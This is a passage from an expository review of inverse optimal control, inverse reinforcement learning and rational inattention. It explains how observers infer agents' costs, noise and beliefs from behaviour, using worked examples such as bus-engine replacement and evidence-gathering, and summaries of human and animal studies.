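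Multiplying the probabilities from step 3 gives the likelihood of the whole movement. The observer repeats the procedure with other trial values and keeps those with the highest likelihood.

Suppose that in the pointer task, measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the hand adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.06. The target jumps by 1, and the pointer of an unknown person, either Irwin or Jones, goes to 0.30 in the first step. This response is equally probable for both, since each one's first response has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10, but it implies different beliefs about the target. If the person is Irwin, his estimate of the target is now probably about 0.66, and his next response should be about 0.33. If the person is Jones, the estimate is about 0.33 and the next response should be about 0.40. The second response therefore helps to identify the person.

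For linear systems with ordinary Gaussian noise, these calculations are exact. When the noise depends on the action, one random quantity is multiplied by another and the result is no longer Gaussian, so Schultheis and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance.

Real limbs are nonlinear. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) explains that for nonlinear systems with noise, there is usually no formula for the agent's expected future cost. This makes it harder to infer the cost function from behaviour. Straub and colleagues (2023) address the problem by using linear approximations around the recorded movement. This also saves computing time, because the observer no longer has to search for the agent's best path under each set of trial parameter values. Their method can estimate noise as well as costs.

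### How accurately the methods recover costs

Schultheis and colleagues simulated reaches with a single joint and inferred the costs of effort and of any remaining speed or acceleration at the end of the reach. With 100 simulated reaches, the typical error was 0.027 on a logarithmic scale, or a few percent of the true value. When they ignored how noise depends on the action, the error rose to 1.766, so the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of more than five. Using constant noise of the right average size reduced the error only to 0.702.

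Schultheis and colleagues then applied the method to a rhesus monkey's reaches, and movements simulated with the inferred costs looked much like the real ones. This is weaker evidence than the simulated test because nobody knows the monkey's true costs. In all these tests, they also treated the noise and the dynamics as known, so the results don't show whether an observer can separate costs from unknown perceptual noise.

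Straub and colleagues tested that in simulations of four tasks: reaching with a two-jointed arm, walking to a target, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. For each task they simulated 100 agents with different parameters and 50 movements per agent. In the reaching task, for example, the unknowns were the cost of effort, the cost of speed at the end, the motor noise and the observation noise. They compared their method with a standard one from inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees the true state but chooses its actions partly at random. The median errors, as a share of the true values, were:

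| Task | Tracking the agent's belief | Assuming the agent sees the state |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 11% | 93% |
| Walking to a target | 31% | 199% |
| Pendulum | 12% | 221% |
| Pole on a cart | 41% | 382% |

They also tested whether the method could detect when an agent approaches a light only to locate itself, rather than because it prefers being near the light. The agent had to reach a target, and its observations of its own position became noisier the further it was from the light. Its cost function could include a penalty for being away from the light. The first simulated agent had no such penalty and approached the light only to reduce its uncertainty about its position. The method correctly inferred that there was no penalty, whereas fitting the standard model led to the false conclusion that the agent wanted to be near the light for its own sake.

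Straub and colleagues present this as evidence that their method can separate perceptual uncertainty from costs. A larger test in their appendix, with 100 sets of parameters, supports a narrower claim. Their method estimated perceptual noise fairly accurately, while the standard method failed completely. But both methods were about equally good at estimating the penalty for being away from the light, and the standard method was better at locating the target. One likely reason is that an agent that plans for its own uncertainty goes to the light anyway. In their simulations, adding the penalty hardly changed the agent's path, so the path contained little information about that cost.

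All these tests used simulated agents that solved the task as the method assumes. The observer also has to supply the form of the dynamics, the noise and the cost function. The agent's beliefs have to be roughly Gaussian, which rules out someone who thinks a lost key is either by the door or under the sofa, since the average of the two places is somewhere they don't expect it to be. Straub and colleagues add that models with many unknown parameters may have several solutions. When Rothkopf and Hayhoe reviewed this work in October 2025, nobody had yet applied such methods to long natural tasks such as walking over rough ground, and they considered it an open question whether the methods would scale.

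### What tracking experiments show about perception

Experimenters who only want to measure perception can still get distorted estimates if they ignore costs. In a traditional eyesight experiment, people make hundreds of separate judgements. A faster method is to have them follow a moving target with a cursor for a few minutes and estimate their perceptual noise from how well they follow it. Researchers had analysed such data with a Kalman filter alone, treating the cursor's position as the person's estimate of where the target is.

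Ignoring the effort of movement makes people's eyesight look worse than it is. Suppose someone tracks a target with a filter gain and a control gain of 0.5 each. After the target jumps, the cursor lags by two steps on average, one because the person needs time to be sure of the target's position and one because quick movements take effort. An analyst who ignores effort needs a filter gain of one third to explain the whole lag, which implies measurement noise with a standard deviation 1.7 times the true value.

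Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, reanalysed data from three people who had both tracked a blurred blob and judged its position in a traditional experiment. In the five conditions where the blob was easier to see, estimates of perceptual noise from the Kalman filter alone were 3.46 times as high as those from the traditional experiment. A model with effort costs, variable movements and possibly mistaken beliefs about the target reduced this ratio to 2.39. In the hardest condition, it reduced the ratio from 5.87 to 4.40.

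Costs and motor noise therefore explain part of the discrepancy, but most of it remains unexplained. Straub and Rothkopf suggest that people may partly give up on targets they can hardly see, which would violate the model's assumption that effort costs are the same in every condition. The visual system also combines information over longer periods when contrast is low. Traditional tasks often give different estimates of the same person's perceptual noise, so the model's estimates needn't match those from any one task.

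The full model predicted the tracking data far better than the Kalman filter did for all three people, even after a correction for the full model's extra parameters. In simulations, two minutes of tracking narrowed the estimate of perceptual noise to between 0.8 and 1.3 times its true value, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 times for a traditional experiment of about 20 minutes.

Two of the three people also tracked the target as if its velocity carried over from one moment to the next, when it actually moved at random, without momentum. An observer who assumed that these two people understood the target's movement would have had to attribute the resulting overshoots to something else, perhaps their costs.

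### Agents that act well on a wrong model

In inverse rational control, the observer also infers such mistaken beliefs. Wu, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Rational thoughts in neural codes*, assume that an animal chooses the actions that are best under its own model of the task, which may be wrong. The observer then looks for the internal model and reward function that together make the animal's behaviour most probable. They tested the method on simulated animals searching for food.

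*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended inverse rational control to continuous movement. The method uses one set of parameters for how the world works, which the experimenter knows, and another for how the animal thinks the world works and what the animal wants. For example, an animal may walk at one speed but believe it is walking at another.

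As in the work on bean bags and pucks, they first train a neural network to stand in for every agent in the family, but this network acts on a belief instead of a single measurement. They then generate 50 sequences of observations that the animal might have made, calculate how well the network's actions match the animal's recorded movements, and adjust the parameters to improve the match. They repeat this until the parameters stop improving.

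Kwon and colleagues tested the method on a virtual-reality task in which a "firefly" flashes on the ground and disappears, and the subject has to travel to where it was. The ground gives a sense of speed but has no landmarks, so the subject must work out its position from its own movement. With about 500 fireflies, the method accurately recovered the parameters of simulated agents. They did not apply it to real animals in this study.

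If the observer allows for the agent's model being wrong, the same behaviour has one more possible explanation. A monkey that always stops after 80 percent of the distance may overestimate its speed by 25 percent and believe that it has arrived. Or it may know exactly where it is and have an effort cost like Ford's. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by leaving the firefly visible. A monkey that misjudges its speed could then see that it had stopped short and keep going, but one with a high effort cost would still stop early.

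Kwon and colleagues limit the possible explanations by considering only internal models with the same structure as the real task but different parameter values. If a monkey misunderstood the task in another way, for instance by believing that fireflies move after they disappear, the method would still produce an estimate, but the estimated costs might wrongly account for behaviour caused by that belief.

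### Checking inferred aims against instructions

With people, experimenters can check an inferred aim by telling participants what to aim for. Sadeghi, Sharif Razavian and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys*, did this with a cursor that tends to run off the screen. If $x$ is the cursor's position and $p$ the position of the subject's hand, the cursor moves with velocity

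$$\dot x = \lambda\,(x + p)$$

where a higher $\lambda$ makes the task harder. The subject succeeds by keeping the cursor on the screen for six seconds. One way is to keep bringing it back to the centre. Another is to hold the hand exactly opposite the cursor, which stops the cursor wherever it happens to be.

Sadeghi and colleagues simulated an agent with a filter and a feedback gain under two cost functions, one that penalised the cursor's distance from the centre and one that penalised its speed. The agent succeeded about equally often under both, but the cursor swung back and forth around the centre when distance was penalised and drifted slowly when speed was. Changing the noise, the delay or the cost of effort did not reproduce this difference. Whether the cursor swung or drifted therefore depended on the cost the researchers wanted to identify, and very little on how well the agent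 could perceive the cursor.

They trained a classifier on the simulations to identify the aim behind a single trial. On new simulated trials, it mistook the distance aim for the speed aim 6.2 percent of the time, and made the opposite mistake 5.5 percent of the time. Then they told six people to keep the cursor at the centre and six others to keep it still anywhere on the screen. The classifier's average result was correct for each of the 12 people, although it was trained without human data.

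Two monkeys had performed the same task in an earlier study. According to the classifier, Monkey I mostly tried to keep the cursor still, while Monkey J mostly tried to keep it at the centre. The results for the instructed people make this more credible than a good fit alone would. But the classifier can only assign a monkey one of these two aims or classify its movements as uncertain. If a monkey had a third aim, its movements could still resemble those produced by one of the two, and the classifier might assign it that aim with high confidence.

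## Inferring what it costs an agent to gather evidence

An agent that can choose when to act also chooses how much evidence to gather first. A doctor can order another test before she prescribes, and a driver looking for a turning can slow down to read the signs. Gathering evidence takes time, attention or mental effort, as well as any physical effort the action itself requires. An agent that finds this costly will decide on weaker evidence, so an observer can try to infer the cost from when the agent stops looking.

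In the earlier example of a subject who pays for samples, the best number of samples did not depend on what the samples showed, but usually it does. A doctor whose first test is decisive, for example, has no reason to order a second. This kind of problem is called optimal stopping. After each piece of evidence, the agent continues only if the expected gain from more evidence exceeds its cost.

Suppose a correct guess between two states earns 1, a wrong guess earns nothing and each look costs $c$. If the agent's probability for one of the states is $g$, its expected return $V(g)$ satisfies

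$$V(g) = \max\big\{\,g,\;\; 1-g,\;\; \mathbb{E}[V(g')] - c\,\big\}$$

where $g'$ is its belief after the next look. The three options are to guess one state, to guess the other and to keep looking. $V$ appears on both sides because the agent will face the same choice again after the next look. This makes the problem a small POMDP, in which the agent's actions never change the state. Drugowitsch (2015), in *Notes on Normative Solutions to the Speed-Accuracy Trade-Off in Perceptual Decision-Making*, solves a version with continuous evidence, and points out that an agent who cared only about accuracy would never stop looking.

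### What a single look reveals

Owen wins a prize of 1 if he correctly guesses which of two equally likely states is the true one. Each look points to the true state 70 percent of the time, and he can take as many looks as he likes. He always takes one look and then guesses the state it pointed to.

Without looking, he would be right half the time, and with one look he is right 70 percent of the time. The look is worth 0.2 to him, so 0.2 is an upper limit on its cost.

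The lower limit comes from his decision not to look again. After one look he is 70 percent sure. A second look would either agree with the first, with probability $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$, and make him 84.5 percent sure, or disagree and leave him at 50 percent. If he had to guess after that, he would be right with probability $0.58 \times 0.845 + 0.42 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, the same as after one look.

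A second look is therefore useful only if it can lead to a third. When the two looks disagree, Owen is back where he started and can take another look, which is worth $0.7 - c$ to him instead of 0.5. The expected return from looking again is

$$0.58 \times 0.845 + 0.42\,(0.7 - c) - c \;=\; 0.784 - 1.42c$$

Stopping gives him 0.7, so he prefers to stop if $c$ is above $0.084/1.42 \approx 0.059$. His cost per look is between about 0.059 and 0.2. (Planning for even longer searches does not lower this limit.)

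Reed behaves just like Owen but believes that the looks are only 60 percent accurate. To him, the first look is worth 0.1. A second would agree with it with probability 0.52 and make him 69 percent sure, so looking again has an expected return of

$$0.52 \times 0.692 + 0.48\,(0.6 - c) - c \;=\; 0.648 - 1.48c$$

Stopping gives him 0.6, so his cost is between $0.048/1.48 \approx 0.032$ and 0.1.

The inferred cost thus depends on how reliable the agent thinks its evidence is. Owen and Reed behave identically if a look costs Owen 0.15 and Reed 0.05. Checking their guesses against the truth doesn't reveal the difference, because both are right as often as the looks are, whatever they believe about the looks' reliability.

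The observer could ask Owen and Reed how sure they are after one look, or tell Reed the true accuracy. With a cost of 0.05, Reed would then keep looking until two more looks favoured one state than the other. Varying the prize would also work in principle. Owen starts looking when the prize reaches 0.75 and goes beyond one look when it reaches 2.54, a ratio of 3.4. Reed does so at 0.50 and 1.54, a ratio of 3.1. The ratio depends only on the accuracy the agent believes in, but the observer would have to measure it precisely.

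### A cost that rises during the decision

Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012), in *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, inferred the cost of gathering evidence from the behaviour of two monkeys and six people. The subjects watched moving dots, judged whether the overall motion was left or right, and answered with an eye movement whenever they were ready. The share of dots moving together varied between trials from 0 to 51.2 percent. The monkeys completed 2,615 and 3,534 trials, and the people about 560 each.

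In the model, a subject tries to earn as much as possible per second over the whole series of trials. At each moment there is a level of confidence at which deciding now and continuing to watch are equally good. Dynamic programming normally starts from the costs and works out this level, going backwards from the end of the trial. Drugowitsch and colleagues started from the level of confidence and worked out the cost. At the point of indifference,

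$$c(t)\,\delta t \;=\; \mathbb{E}[V(g',\,t+\delta t)] \;-\; V_{\text{now}}(t) \;-\; \rho\,\delta t$$

Here $c(t)$ is the cost per second of watching at time $t$, $\delta t$ is a short time step, $V_{\text{now}}$ is the expected return from deciding at once and $\rho$ is the subject's average earnings per second, which watching delays. They assumed that the subject never watches for longer than the slowest decision in the data, so the expected return at that time is $V_{\text{now}}$. From there they worked backwards to the start of the trial. At each step they used the equation to find the cost, then used the cost to find the expected return for every possible belief. They began with a guess for $\rho$ and adjusted it until the results were consistent.

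This requires the subject's confidence at the moment of each decision, which nobody had recorded. Drugowitsch and colleagues inferred it from accuracy. If 80 percent of the decisions made at a certain time were correct, they assumed the subject was 80 percent sure at that time. This assumption is right for an agent that weighs the evidence correctly and knows how often each motion strength occurs, but Reed is right 70 percent of the time and only 60 percent sure. Using the assumption for him would give a cost above 0.059, when his actual cost is 0.05. The subjects had practised a great deal, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not test it.

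The cost changed as subjects spent longer gathering evidence. For the monkeys, it stayed roughly flat and then climbed steeply, after about 400 milliseconds for one and 650 for the other. For the people, it was flat for about 200 milliseconds, dipped slightly below zero, and then rose more gently than for either monkey. These costs are in units of the reward for a correct answer. The researchers didn't know how much subjects minded being wrong, so they tried penalties of zero, one and two times that reward, and the shape of the curve stayed much the same.

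The monkeys' behaviour also suggests a cost without any of these calculations. The experimenters withheld the reward until a minimum time had passed, so answering early saved no time and gave up evidence. One monkey still made 51 percent of its decisions before that time, and the other 92 percent. The inferred costs began to rise near the minimum time, which differed between the monkeys. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that the monkeys allocated their attention to suit the task, since a purely metabolic cost would not follow the experimenters' schedule.

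The method allows the cost to take any shape over time, so it can make many patterns of falling accuracy look optimal. However, the model passed some separate tests. A single stopping rule for all motion strengths predicted how accuracy changed over time at each strength, and the monkeys' brain activity fitted such a rule. These results support the idea that subjects decide when to stop based on their belief and the time elapsed. They are weaker evidence for the particular cost curve, and the researchers say more work is needed to confirm directly that subjects maximise their reward.

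### Why people may settle for less certainty over time

An agent may require less confidence over time even if its costs are not rising. Suppose half of the pictures Owen sees are blank, and he cannot tell which. Looking at a blank picture is no better than tossing a coin. At first, one look raises his chance of guessing correctly by 0.1. After ten looks that split evenly, the picture is probably blank, and another look would raise his chance by only 0.06. Giving up at that point can be sensible even if every look costs the same.

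Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, show that the amount of evidence an agent requires can change over time without any explicit cost of looking, if the agent wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time. When some trials are very hard, the best agent requires less evidence as time passes. When the trials are a mixture of easy and medium, it requires the same amount or more. An observer who is wrong about which mixture the agent expects will therefore be wrong about how the agent's cost of looking changes over time. Drugowitsch and colleagues included the mixture in their model, so the mixture alone does not explain the rising costs they found. However, they assumed that the subjects knew the mixture.

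Experimenters can test whether people respond to the cost of time by changing it. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, did this with four people and a similar moving-dots task. Participants gained a point for each correct answer, lost one for each error and tried to earn as many points per minute as they could. After ten sessions, the experimenters secretly gave half of the trials a random deadline. If a participant had not answered by then, the computer cancelled the trial as though they had blinked or looked away. After twenty sessions with deadlines, the experimenters ran ten more without them.

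The deadlines would have cancelled about 10 percent of trials if participants had responded as before, but participants sped up and lost fewer than 5 percent. Their reaction times fell by 34 percent on trials with no overall motion but only 9 percent on those with the strongest motion. Kira and colleagues calculated these reductions from trials without deadlines, because deadlines would have removed slow responses. Accuracy fell slightly. Three of the four participants became markedly faster within a single session, after only 9 to 12 cancellations.

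Kira and colleagues then estimated how much evidence each participant required to make a decision at each moment, without assuming how that requirement changed over time. It fell during a trial and was lower once there were deadlines. The lower requirement explained almost all of the increase in speed. With or without deadlines, participants earned about 99 percent of the points that the best possible rule would have earned.

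That figure supports the model, but it also poses a problem for inferring costs. The best rules were similar for all four participants, but the rules they actually used differed in shape from person to person. Inferring the cost of time from those rules would therefore give a different cost for each participant. Yet participants lost only about 1 percent of their points by departing from the best rule, so they had little reason to correct their behaviour.

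When the deadlines ended, three participants slowed down, but they still required less evidence than at the start. Kira and colleagues speculate that these participants still believed, perhaps unconsciously, that time could be costly. An observer who assumed they knew the deadlines had ended would mistake the effect of this belief for a greater dislike of waiting.

### Rational inattention

Economists study the same trade-off under the name "rational inattention", where an agent chooses how much attention to devote, given the cost of attention. The observer sees only how often the agent takes each action in each true state, not its evidence or how long it spent gathering that evidence.

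In an experiment that Dean and Neligh published in 2023, for example, people saw 100 red and blue balls and had to say whether 49 or 51 were red. The two answers were equally likely to be right. Payment was in probability points, each of which added one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed sum of money. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, report the choices of all participants together, which give these results:

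| Points for a correct answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 67% |
| 40 | 71% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 95 | 75% |

Let $P_i(a,s)$ be how often action $a$ and state $s$ occur together in task $i$, and $u_i(a,s)$ the agent's utility from that combination. In 2015, Caplin and Dean gave two conditions that such data must meet if the agent is choosing its attention optimally. One, "no improving action switches", is that for every action $a$ and every alternative $\hat a$,

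$$\sum_s P_i(a,s)\,u_i(a,s) \;\ge\; \sum_s P_i(a,s)\,u_i(\hat a,s)$$

The agent could not do better by always replacing one of its actions with another. For example, when people answer "49", they must be right at least half the time, or they would do better to answer "51" instead.

The other condition is "no improving attention cycles". Let $G_i(P_j)$ be the utility the agent could get in task $i$ by making the best use of the information it had in task $j$. Then for any series of tasks from 1 to $J$, with task $J+1$ meaning task 1 again,

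$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} G_j(P_j) \;\ge\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} G_j(P_{j+1})$$

Reassigning the agent's information among the tasks must not raise the agent's total utility. Reassignment would leave the total cost of attention unchanged, so any improvement would mean that the agent had allocated its attention badly among the tasks. In the ball experiment, this condition requires only that accuracy never fall as the prize rises.

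Caplin and Dean proved that choices meet both conditions if and only if some cost of information makes those choices optimal. The conditions are related to a classical economic test of whether a shopper's purchases at different prices could maximise some utility function. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) establishes a one-to-one correspondence between the two kinds of test.

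The same comparisons put limits on the cost. If we treat the participants as one person, she is right 67 percent of the time for a prize of 5 points and 71 percent of the time for a prize of 40. With the smaller prize, the extra 4 percentage points of accuracy would have earned her $0.04 \times 5 = 0.2$ points, and she passed them up, so the attention they required must cost at least that. She did give this attention when the prize was 40, so it costs at most $0.04 \times 40 = 1.6$ points. Adding up the limits for all three steps in the table puts the cost of going from 67 to 75 percent accuracy between about 2.7 and 5.2 points. We cannot infer the cost of the first 67 percent from her choices, because adding the same amount to the cost of every level of attention would leave those choices the same.

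### Why the observer needs the utility and the prior

Calculating these limits requires knowing how much the participant values a correct answer. Paying her in chances of winning helps, because under expected utility theory 40 points are worth exactly eight times as much as 5. But she may also enjoy being right. If that is worth another 20 points to her, the same choices imply a cost between 4.3 and 6.8 points.

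The observer also needs to know the agent's prior. Suppose Owen can have only one look and declines it. If he thinks the two states equally likely, the look must cost him more than 0.2. If he is already 80 percent sure of one state, a look that is 70 percent accurate could not change his guess, so he would decline it at any positive cost. Even if the states are in fact equally likely, his constant guess passes the test for improving action switches, so the observer could not detect the mistake from the data. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) says that in this line of tests and experiments, the researcher knows people's priors and the payoffs.

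Attention may also have a fixed limit instead of a cost. A participant at her limit would do equally well for 5 points and for 95. Caplin and colleagues tested this idea and rejected it for the ball task, because participants working for 5 points would have gained by being as attentive as they were for 40. They found no strong evidence against a fixed limit in another experiment, where people judged the size of an angle. If higher prizes do not change accuracy in a task, little can be inferred about the cost of attention from choices in that task.

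To get a number instead of a range, researchers assume a formula for the cost. A common one is $\lambda$ times the Shannon mutual information, which measures how much the evidence reduces the agent's uncertainty on average. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) uses this formula to study what can be inferred from the choices of people with different values of $\lambda$. It assumes that a person's prior does not depend on $\lambda$, which could be false if people with a high $\lambda$ have also learned less in the past.

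With two equally likely states and a prize of $r$, this formula implies that the agent is right with probability

$$\frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{1+e^{r/\lambda}}$$

For the ball task, the accuracy at 5 points implies a $\lambda$ of about 7, and the accuracy at 95 points implies about 86. Someone with a $\lambda$ of 7 would almost never be wrong when 95 points were at stake. A single person with this kind of cost therefore cannot have produced the results in the table, although a mixture of people with very different costs might come closer. Dean and Neligh found that choices in their experiments were broadly consistent with some cost of information, and they estimated several cost formulas, including one based on a more general measure of uncertainty.

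### When the observer sees only the final decisions

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply these ideas to optimal stopping, where an agent gathers evidence before deciding. An observer tries to infer how costly each wrong decision is to the agent from its final decisions in at least two environments where these costs differ. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that the observer does not know how long the agent looked, what it saw or how reliable its evidence was.

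The method works because any stopping rule amounts to a single test with a certain accuracy and average cost. Owen's rule of looking once is 70 percent accurate and costs $c$. Waiting until one state is two looks ahead is 84.5 percent accurate and costs $3.45c$ on average. The observer can therefore ignore the individual looks and check whether the agent would have done better by using its rule from one environment in another. This check gives a set of linear inequalities that has a solution if and only if the decisions are consistent with optimal stopping.

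The solutions are sets of possible costs, and the sets can be large. Suppose Owen is right 70 percent of the time in one environment and 84.5 percent in another, and that within each environment both kinds of error are equally bad. The inequalities then imply only that errors cost him at least as much in the second environment as in the first. They would still hold if all the costs were doubled.

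Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy illustrate the method with agents that choose between hypotheses, as Owen does, and agents that search for a hidden target. For limited data, they add a statistical test with known bounds on its error rates. The observer doesn't need to know how reliable the evidence is, but the method assumes that the agent does, so it would still misjudge Reed. It also can't detect an agent that overlooks a better rule in every environment, because it compares only the rules that the agent used.

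## Inverse reinforcement learning when the agent's beliefs are unknown

In planning, unlike in gathering evidence before a single decision, each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so the agent's behaviour depends on what it believes its actions will lead to. For example, a driver may turn into a side street because she likes the street or because she thinks it is a quick way home.

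Inverse reinforcement learning began with a simpler problem, in which the agent sees the current state and knows how its actions change it. Ng and Russell asked which reward functions would make such an agent's policy optimal. Because there are always many, they chose the one under which the policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, so the demonstrator may not clearly outperform the alternatives under any sensible reward. Most later methods assume instead that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones.

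### Softmax choice

Let $r(s,a)$ be the reward (the negative of the cost) for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $T(s' \mid s,a)$ be, as before, the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about the next step compared with the current one. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to:

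$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Under the softmax rule, the agent chooses each action with probability

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad \text{with} \quad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}$$

An action worth 1 more than another is about 2.7 times as likely. (A more general version divides $Q$ by a number that sets how random the choices are.)

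Economists derived the same formula in the 1980s, in work on dynamic discrete choice. In their models the agent always takes the best action, but each action's reward includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer does not. For example, a fleet manager might keep a worn engine because the workshop is full that week. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, the agent's choices look like softmax choices to the observer. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes instead that the agent randomises on purpose, because it earns a bonus for the entropy, or unpredictability, of its choices.

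*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that both explanations lead to the same action values and policy, so no record of states and actions can tell them apart. The formula doesn't depend on whether people care about the entropy of their choices, and Rawat and Rust find it unclear why they would. The formula also predicts well in some settings. Ziebart and colleagues used it in 2008 to model the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths held back for testing.

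### What choices reveal when beliefs are correct

Suppose the observer knows $T$ and $\gamma$, and the agent knows them too. Taking logarithms of the softmax rule gives

$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')$$

Choices therefore show how much better one action is than another in the same state, but not how much of the difference comes from the immediate reward and how much from what happens later.

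Shaw manages a bus fleet. Each year she either keeps a bus's engine or replaces it, in which case the bus starts the next year with a new one. A new engine is worn after a year, and a worn engine stays worn. Her discount factor is 0.9. She replaces 10 percent of new engines and 50 percent of worn ones. By the formula, keeping a new engine is worth $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ more to her than replacing it, and keeping a worn engine is worth the same as replacing it. But she may be indifferent about worn engines because replacing one costs no more than running it, or because replacing one costs more now but reduces her later costs by enough to offset the difference.

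A whole family of rewards fits her choices. Take any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state and change the reward to

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

Potential shaping adds $\Phi(s)$ to the agent's reward in each state and subtracts the $\Phi$ it can expect in the next state. Over time, these terms cancel except for the first $\Phi(s)$, which the agent gets whatever it does. Every action value in state $s$ therefore rises by $\Phi(s)$, so the differences between action values stay the same, and so does the policy.

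Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that softmax choices leave no other ambiguity. For an observed policy $\pi$ and any function $v(s)$ whatsoever, exactly one reward function produces that policy and gives the states the values $v$:

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

With 10 states and 3 actions, there are 30 unknown rewards, but the policy gives only 20 independent numbers because the three action probabilities in each state add up to one. The missing ten numbers are the values of $v$.

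Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives the trivial reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which fits any softmax policy perfectly. It describes an agent that never needs to look ahead, because every state is worth the same to it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that a standard method restricted to such rewards is equivalent to fitting the policy directly, which amounts to copying the behaviour.

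Here are two explanations of Shaw's choices, with the rewards written as costs. The first assumes that a replacement always costs 5, and the second uses the trivial reward:

| | Replacement costs 5 | Trivial reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a new engine | 1.35 | 0.11 |
| Keep a worn engine | 3.55 | 0.69 |
| Replace a new engine | 5 | 2.30 |
| Replace a worn engine | 5 | 0.69 |

Now suppose her supplier can deliver only second-hand engines that are already worn. Replacing a worn engine no longer has any future benefit for her. If the first column is right, she will replace 19 percent of worn engines instead of 50 percent. If the second is right, she will still replace 50 percent.

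### Anchor actions and second environments

The usual remedy in economics is an anchor action, one action in each state whose reward the observer already knows. In John Rust's 1987 model of bus engines the anchor is replacement, because the price of an engine is public. If $a_s$ is the anchor action in state $s$, the softmax rule and the definition of $Q$ together give

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s \mid s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a_s)\,V(s')$$

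Only $V$ is unknown here, and there is one equation for each state. For a new engine, $V = -5 + 2.30 + 0.9V$, so $V = -27.0$. For a worn engine, $V = -5 + 0.69 - 0.9 \times 27.0 = -28.6$. Putting these values into the formula for $r$ gives the other costs in the first column.

Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) of people reading fiction in paid instalments. These readers can always stop, and Lee and colleagues used that option as an anchor by setting its reward at zero.

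Kang calls the anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, because an observer can fit any policy with any anchor, so the fit can't reveal a wrong one, but a wrong anchor can make predictions wrong. Adding the same amount to every reward does no harm. But suppose Shaw can resell a nearly new engine, so that replacing one costs her 4, while replacing a worn one still costs 5. An observer who assumed that both cost 5 would predict that she will replace 19 percent of worn engines under the new supplier, when she would replace 9 percent.

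Another remedy is to watch the agent in a second environment, with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. Cao and colleagues proved that two policies from agents with the same reward determine that reward up to an added constant if the environments differ enough that any other change to the reward would alter at least one of the policies.

Shaw's two suppliers pass this test. Her choices under the first supplier leave one important quantity unknown, how much more a bus with a new engine is worth to her than one with a worn engine. Under the second supplier, both actions lead to a worn engine, so her choices depend only on immediate costs. If she replaces 19 percent of worn engines there, keeping one must cost 1.45 less than replacing it. She was indifferent under the first supplier, so the prospect of a new engine next year must have offset that 1.45 difference.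 Dividing 1.45 by the discount factor of 0.9 gives the missing difference in value, 1.61, which lets us recover all the costs in the first column, up to a constant.

Cao and colleagues also tested this in a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and a randomly generated reward. From one policy, their program found rewards that reproduced the behaviour almost exactly but were wrong. When they added the policy of an agent with the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25 instead of 0.95, the program consistently recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors. They gave the program the exact policies, but an observer with real data has to estimate them. If the environments are too alike, small errors in these estimates can become large errors in the reward.

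A researcher can also restrict the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) separated reward from dynamics by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and that the environment is deterministic. Rawat and Rust describe a test of this method on a simulated four-legged ant. After the researchers disabled two of its legs, an agent trained with an earlier method failed completely because its learned reward included the original dynamics, while an agent with the separated reward learned to crawl. The restriction would not suit Shaw because her costs depend on her actions.

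### When the beliefs are unknown too

All these remedies take $T$ as known and assume that the agent knows it too. This is the assumption of correct beliefs that Manski criticised, which economists call rational expectations. It lets the observer estimate $T$ from what happens after each action. Some newer methods learn directly from recorded transitions without estimating $T$, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods implicitly make the same assumption.

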